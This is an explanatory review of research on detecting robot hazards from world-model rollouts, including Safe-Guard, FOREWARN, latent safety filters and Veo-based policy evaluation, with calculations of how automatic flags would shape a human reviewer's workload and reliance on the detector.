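On the benchmark, imagined pictures cut the average error from 8.0% to 4.3%, and perfect prediction would have cut it to 2.1%. The pictures helped much less when they did not show the result of the particular commands under review. On the policy's own proposals, the error was about 10% even with true pictures of the outcome, so a better world model alone would not make this detector reliable.

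The paper's main score on the same benchmark is 94.2% rather than 95.7% because it comes from different copies of Safe-Guard. For the table, the researchers fine-tuned a network they had trained on earlier data, using 1,813 simulated examples. For the main score, they trained new copies from scratch on about 22,000 examples whose origins were fully recorded and which shared no scenes with the benchmark. The 94.2% is the safer estimate of overall accuracy, while the table is more useful for comparing the pictures. The copies trained from scratch scored 92.1% on 1,352 new examples.

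The pictures helped most with objects that slip or fall, raising balanced accuracy from 79.6% to 87.5% in new scenes. For collisions, they raised it only from 88.4% to 91.0%, probably because the commands already show where the arm will go. A kettle spill is more like a slip in this respect.

These figures don't measure how well a person would do with the same pictures. Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy fell by 36.8 points when the researchers gave it the wrong commands, compared with 10.9 for the wrong pictures, so it relies heavily on numbers that a reviewer watching a clip doesn't have. Sample pictures from the real robot blur badly after about 0.3 seconds, and after a second they show at most the rough layout and the arm's position. Yet without imagined pictures, hazards on that robot rose from 6 to 13 in 60 runs. A network can evidently get useful information from pictures from which a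 person would learn very little.

### General-purpose models as judges

Shan and colleagues also tested ten general-purpose AI models on the benchmark. The best, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 73.0%. These models received the current images and the commands but no imagined pictures, so the comparison doesn't measure how well they find hazards in a rollout.

In a further test, giving three of the models the imagined pictures raised their scores by 2.5 to 3 points. GPT-6-Astra rose from 72.5% to 75.5%, then to 78.0% with a drawing of the gripper's path, and to 81.0% with the labelling rules and a few worked examples.

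The gap almost closed on tasks absent from Safe-Guard's training. On a sample of 200 such cases, GPT-6-Astra scored 74.4% with all the extra information, and Safe-Guard scored 77.0%. GPT-6-Astra found 43 of the 57 hazards, compared with 36 for Safe-Guard, but it also flagged 27% of the safe cases, compared with 9%. The three models typically took 21 to 48 seconds per case, which is too slow for a moving robot but acceptable for reviewing typical situations in advance.

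### FOREWARN: futures described in words

A reviewer could also read a description of a rollout instead of watching it. FOREWARN, introduced in *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), produces such descriptions. A policy proposes 100 plans, and FOREWARN merges them into six. A world model predicts the latent states that would follow from each plan. A language model, fine-tuned to take latent states as input, describes each outcome, for example by stating which part of a cup the robot grasps, and then picks the plan that best fits the instruction. The process takes 3.7 seconds.

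The researchers compared the descriptions with what really happened when a robot picked up a cup or a bag of crisps:

| System | Input | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN | Latent states of the real outcome | 85% |
| FOREWARN | Predicted latent states | 82% |
| GPT-4o | Real images | 52% |
| GPT-4o | Images decoded from the prediction | 35% |

GPT-4o is an old model and had no special training for the task, so a current model would probably do better. Comparing each system's scores on real and predicted outcomes is more informative. Using predictions lowered FOREWARN's score by 3 points and GPT-4o's by 17. Some of GPT-4o's larger loss may have come from the decoder, which FOREWARN doesn't use. If so, a human reviewer who depends on decoded images would face the same loss.

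Descriptions also make it easier to change what counts as a hazard. Wu and colleagues first instructed the robot to grasp the cup by its handle, then told the system that the handle had oil on it. FOREWARN still succeeded in 80% of trials, while a classifier trained to recognise success under the original instruction fell from 80% to zero. However, a description can help only if it mentions the relevant detail. A description of the robot's grip, for example, would not reveal the water level in a kettle. FOREWARN also describes only the most likely future of each plan, so it would miss a spill that happens one time in 20.

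Among later systems, DREAMSTEER scores decoded images without writing descriptions. Cui and colleagues found that its scorer's ratings of imagined rollouts had a correlation of 0.66 with its ratings of the matching real clips, but these ratings measure progress on the task, not danger. Shan and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model as a FOREWARN-style checker. It scored 89.4% on their 1,352 new examples, compared with 92.1% for Safe-Guard.

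### Latent safety filters: hazards that are already unavoidable

Some hazards become unavoidable before they become visible. Once a robot has jerked a full kettle, the water may spill whatever the arm does next. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, designed latent safety filters for such cases. A classifier gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the failure has already happened. The filter then learns a value for each state:

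```
V(z) = min( ℓ(z),  max over actions a of the average V(z') )
```

Here z' is the state that the world model predicts after action a. A negative V means that even the best actions lead to failure. Suppose the kettle is tilting but no water has left it, so ℓ is 0.5. If the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2, V is the smaller of the two numbers, −0.2, and the filter already treats the tilt as unsafe. Before each action, the filter checks the value of the state that would follow. If that value is too low, it substitutes the safest known action.

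In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter cut the share of trials with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. In one example, the filter flagged the failure at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip, while the classifier detected it at step 28, after they had fallen. When a real arm lifted an open bag of sweets, the number of runs with a spill fell by 63.6%, which works out at 4 of 15 runs, down from 11.

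A reviewer who received such a warning might see nothing wrong in the clip, because the spill would come after its last frame. The display would need to show the reason for the warning or extend the rollout until the spill appears.

Nakamura and colleagues note that any safety assurance depends on the data used to train the world model and the classifier. When they trained a model on a simulated car that never turned right, the filter wrongly classified states as unsafe if avoiding a crash required a right turn. This error was cautious, but *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the opposite risk, in which an optimistic model predicts a harmless outcome for a dangerous action. The filter it proposes compares earlier predictions with what the robot observed. Large errors widen the set of states the filter treats as possible, and it acts on the lowest value, V, in that set. If V is 0.4 at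 the best estimate but −0.1 elsewhere in the set, the filter treats the situation as unsafe. The filter relies on errors the robot has already observed, so it may give little warning of the first one.

A filter also can't separate situations that look the same to the encoder. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proposes measuring this problem by the share of safe transitions that fall in the same cell of the latent space as an unsafe one. If full and empty kettles looked alike and this share were 15%, a filter that blocked every unsafe transition would also have to block 15% of the safe ones.

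### A search for unsafe behaviour in generated video

Researchers at Google DeepMind have come closest to a human reviewer's task. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show. They then ran robot policies inside it for eight seconds at a time.

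To check whether the videos were realistic, the researchers tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the simulator and on real robots. People watched the generated videos and judged whether each attempt succeeded. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real ones. Robot models in other studies tend to have the opposite error, showing successes that would not happen in reality.

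The team also changed the scenes by adding toys, coloured cloths or unfamiliar objects, and recreated the changes in the real world. For the best policy, predicted and real success rates across the four kinds of change had a correlation of 0.86. The videos showed why the policy often failed with unfamiliar objects. When asked to pick up a pink brush, for instance, it reached for a banana.

For the safety test, the team generated requests and matching scenes that contained a danger, such as a knife or a person's hand. The AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only those in which safety depended on both the request and the image. An image editor added the dangerous items to a real photograph from the overhead camera, and a version of Veo generated the other three views. The team then ran the policy in the simulator and looked for unsafe behaviour.

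The paper describes two examples in detail. In the imagined rollouts, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close it. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved as predicted.

This shows that rollouts from a learned model can reveal real hazards before the robot runs in that situation. But the paper doesn't report how many unsafe behaviours the search missed, or what share of the apparent hazards were false. The generator also makes mistakes, such as showing an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Choromanski and colleagues plan to replace the human judges with vision-language models, so it would be useful to measure first how well the humans do.

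### People and automatic evaluators on the same videos

*SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with an automatic evaluator on 240 robot videos. The videos came from a conventional physics simulator, and the evaluator used the simulator's exact record of positions and contacts. The study therefore did not test imagined futures, but it does suggest what people can see in such videos.

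Reviewers knew the safety requirement for each task but not the evaluator's verdict. With the human judgements as the reference, the evaluator's precision was 95.8% and its recall was 98.8%. These percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | People said unsafe | People said safe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator said unsafe | 160 | 7 |
| Evaluator said safe | 2 | 71 |

Luo and colleagues warn that the human judgements may contain errors, because brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see in rendered video. If the evaluator was right about the seven disputed cases in the top row, people missed about 4% of the violations. But conditions were favourable, since about two-thirds of the videos showed a violation and reviewers knew what to look for. Brief contacts would probably be even harder to see in decoded rollouts, which are blurrier than rendered video.

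People can also mistake harmless contact for a hazard. On Shan and colleagues' 300-question benchmark, two annotators disagreed with the automatic labels in eight cases, all of them grazing contacts that the annotators had treated as hazards. A third annotator agreed with the labels that these contacts were safe. Where a simulator or tracker can measure contact, it makes sense to have people set a force limit beforehand and software record the force of each contact.

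### Sorting the 1,280 kettle rollouts

Suppose 2% of the kettle robot's rollouts are hazardous, and a detector correctly classifies 92% of the hazardous ones and 92% of the safe ones. That accuracy is close to Safe-Guard's on the 1,352 new examples, where its chosen copy found 92.5% of the hazards and flagged 8.1% of the safe cases.

| | Hazardous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 100 | 124 |
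| Not flagged | 2 | 1,154 | 1,156 |
| Total | 26 | 1,254 | 1,280 |

The reviewer has 124 clips to watch, which takes about six minutes instead of 64. Only about one flag in five is correct, because safe rollouts are much more common than hazardous ones. The two missed hazards are among the clips that nobody will watch.

Shan and colleagues' trials produced similar proportions. In one run, the policy proposed 9,936 movements, of which 178 (1.8%) were hazardous. Safe-Guard rejected 666 movements, of which 146 (22%) were hazardous. It let the other 32 hazardous movements through.

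Sorting could also help the reviewer notice a larger share of the hazards shown, since people miss fewer hazards when hazards are more common, and 19% of the flagged clips contain one. If the reviewer notices 70% of the hazards in either case, they find about 18 of the 26 by watching every clip and about 16 by watching only the flagged clips. If seeing hazards more often raises that figure to 88%, they find about 21 in the six-minute review of flagged clips, more than in the full review.

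When Shan and colleagues lowered Safe-Guard's threshold from 0.60 to 0.30, hazardous trials fell from 12.5% to 5.6%, but the share of rejected movements rose from 3.1% to 9.8%. A reviewer would then have about three times as many clips to watch.

Someone should check automatic flags, like those from a human reviewer, before the robot rejects a plan. If the detector falsely flags 8% of safe rollouts, only about 19% of completely safe plans would get through 20 rollouts without a flag, or somewhat more if the false flags cluster on certain plans.

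### Hazards outside the detector's training

These calculations assume that the kettle's hazards resemble those in the detector's training data. Safe-Guard's training data includes collisions, dropped objects and knives near hands, but no spilled liquids.

Shan and colleagues tested Safe-Guard on unfamiliar hazards by leaving one type at a time out of its training. On average, it detected 61.3% of hazards of the omitted type. It did best when the new hazard resembled an old one. Its lowest detection rate was 44%, for objects that slip gradually from the gripper, even though its training included objects that the gripper released too early. At a detection rate of 61.3%, about 10 of the kettle's 26 hazardous rollouts would go unflagged instead of two. The reviewer's queue would be nearly as long, so the reviewer couldn't tell from its length that more hazards were being missed.

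Safe-Guard also helped less on four tasks absent from its training, where it lowered the share of hazardous trials from 29.8% to 17.3%.

The detector and the policy also rely on the same video network for predictions. Shan and colleagues point out that if the network cannot predict a hazard, the policy may propose a plan that leads to it and Safe-Guard may accept that plan. A separate world model might miss different hazards, but Safe-Guard was slightly less accurate with one (94.2% on the benchmark instead of 95.7%). A team could run Safe-Guard with both models and have a person review the rollouts when the results differ. The person could also review rollouts whose predictions appear unreliable, since a low risk score means little if the imagined future is wrong.

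### Reliance on the flags

No one in these trials reviewed rollouts with the help of automatic flags. WAtcher, FOREWARN and the latent safety filters run without human reviewers, and Luo and colleagues hid the evaluator's verdicts from their reviewers. How people would respond to the flags is therefore unknown, but two opposite errors seem likely.

Reviewers may trust the absence of a flag too much. In the kettle example, 99.8% of the unflagged clips are safe, so a reviewer who checks a few will nearly always find nothing and may stop checking. Reviewers may also start to distrust the flags, since about four in five are false alarms, and someone who has just dismissed several may dismiss the next one too quickly. Showing the imagined frame and the command behind each flag might help by giving the reviewer a specific claim to check. Safe-Guard can supply the command. For 78% of the hazards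 it detected, the command with the highest risk was within two commands of the actual event.

Spot checks of unflagged clips do little to protect any single decision. If a reviewer watches 100 of the 1,156 at random, which takes five minutes, the sample has only about a 17% chance of including either of the two missed hazards. The checks are more useful over time. After 100 decisions, the reviewer would have watched 10,000 unflagged clips, about 18 of which would contain a hazard. The team could then roughly estimate how often the detector misses hazards that the world model predicts, and would have examples for retraining the detector.

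It would be fairly easy to test whether reviewers rely too much on automatic flags. Researchers could give the same rollouts to three groups of reviewers. The first would see no flags, the second would see flags from the start, and the third would record a judgement before seeing the flags. Some hazards should have no flag, and some flags should be false. If the second group misses more of the unflagged hazards than the first, the flags are making people less careful. The third group's results would show whether an independent first look prevents this.
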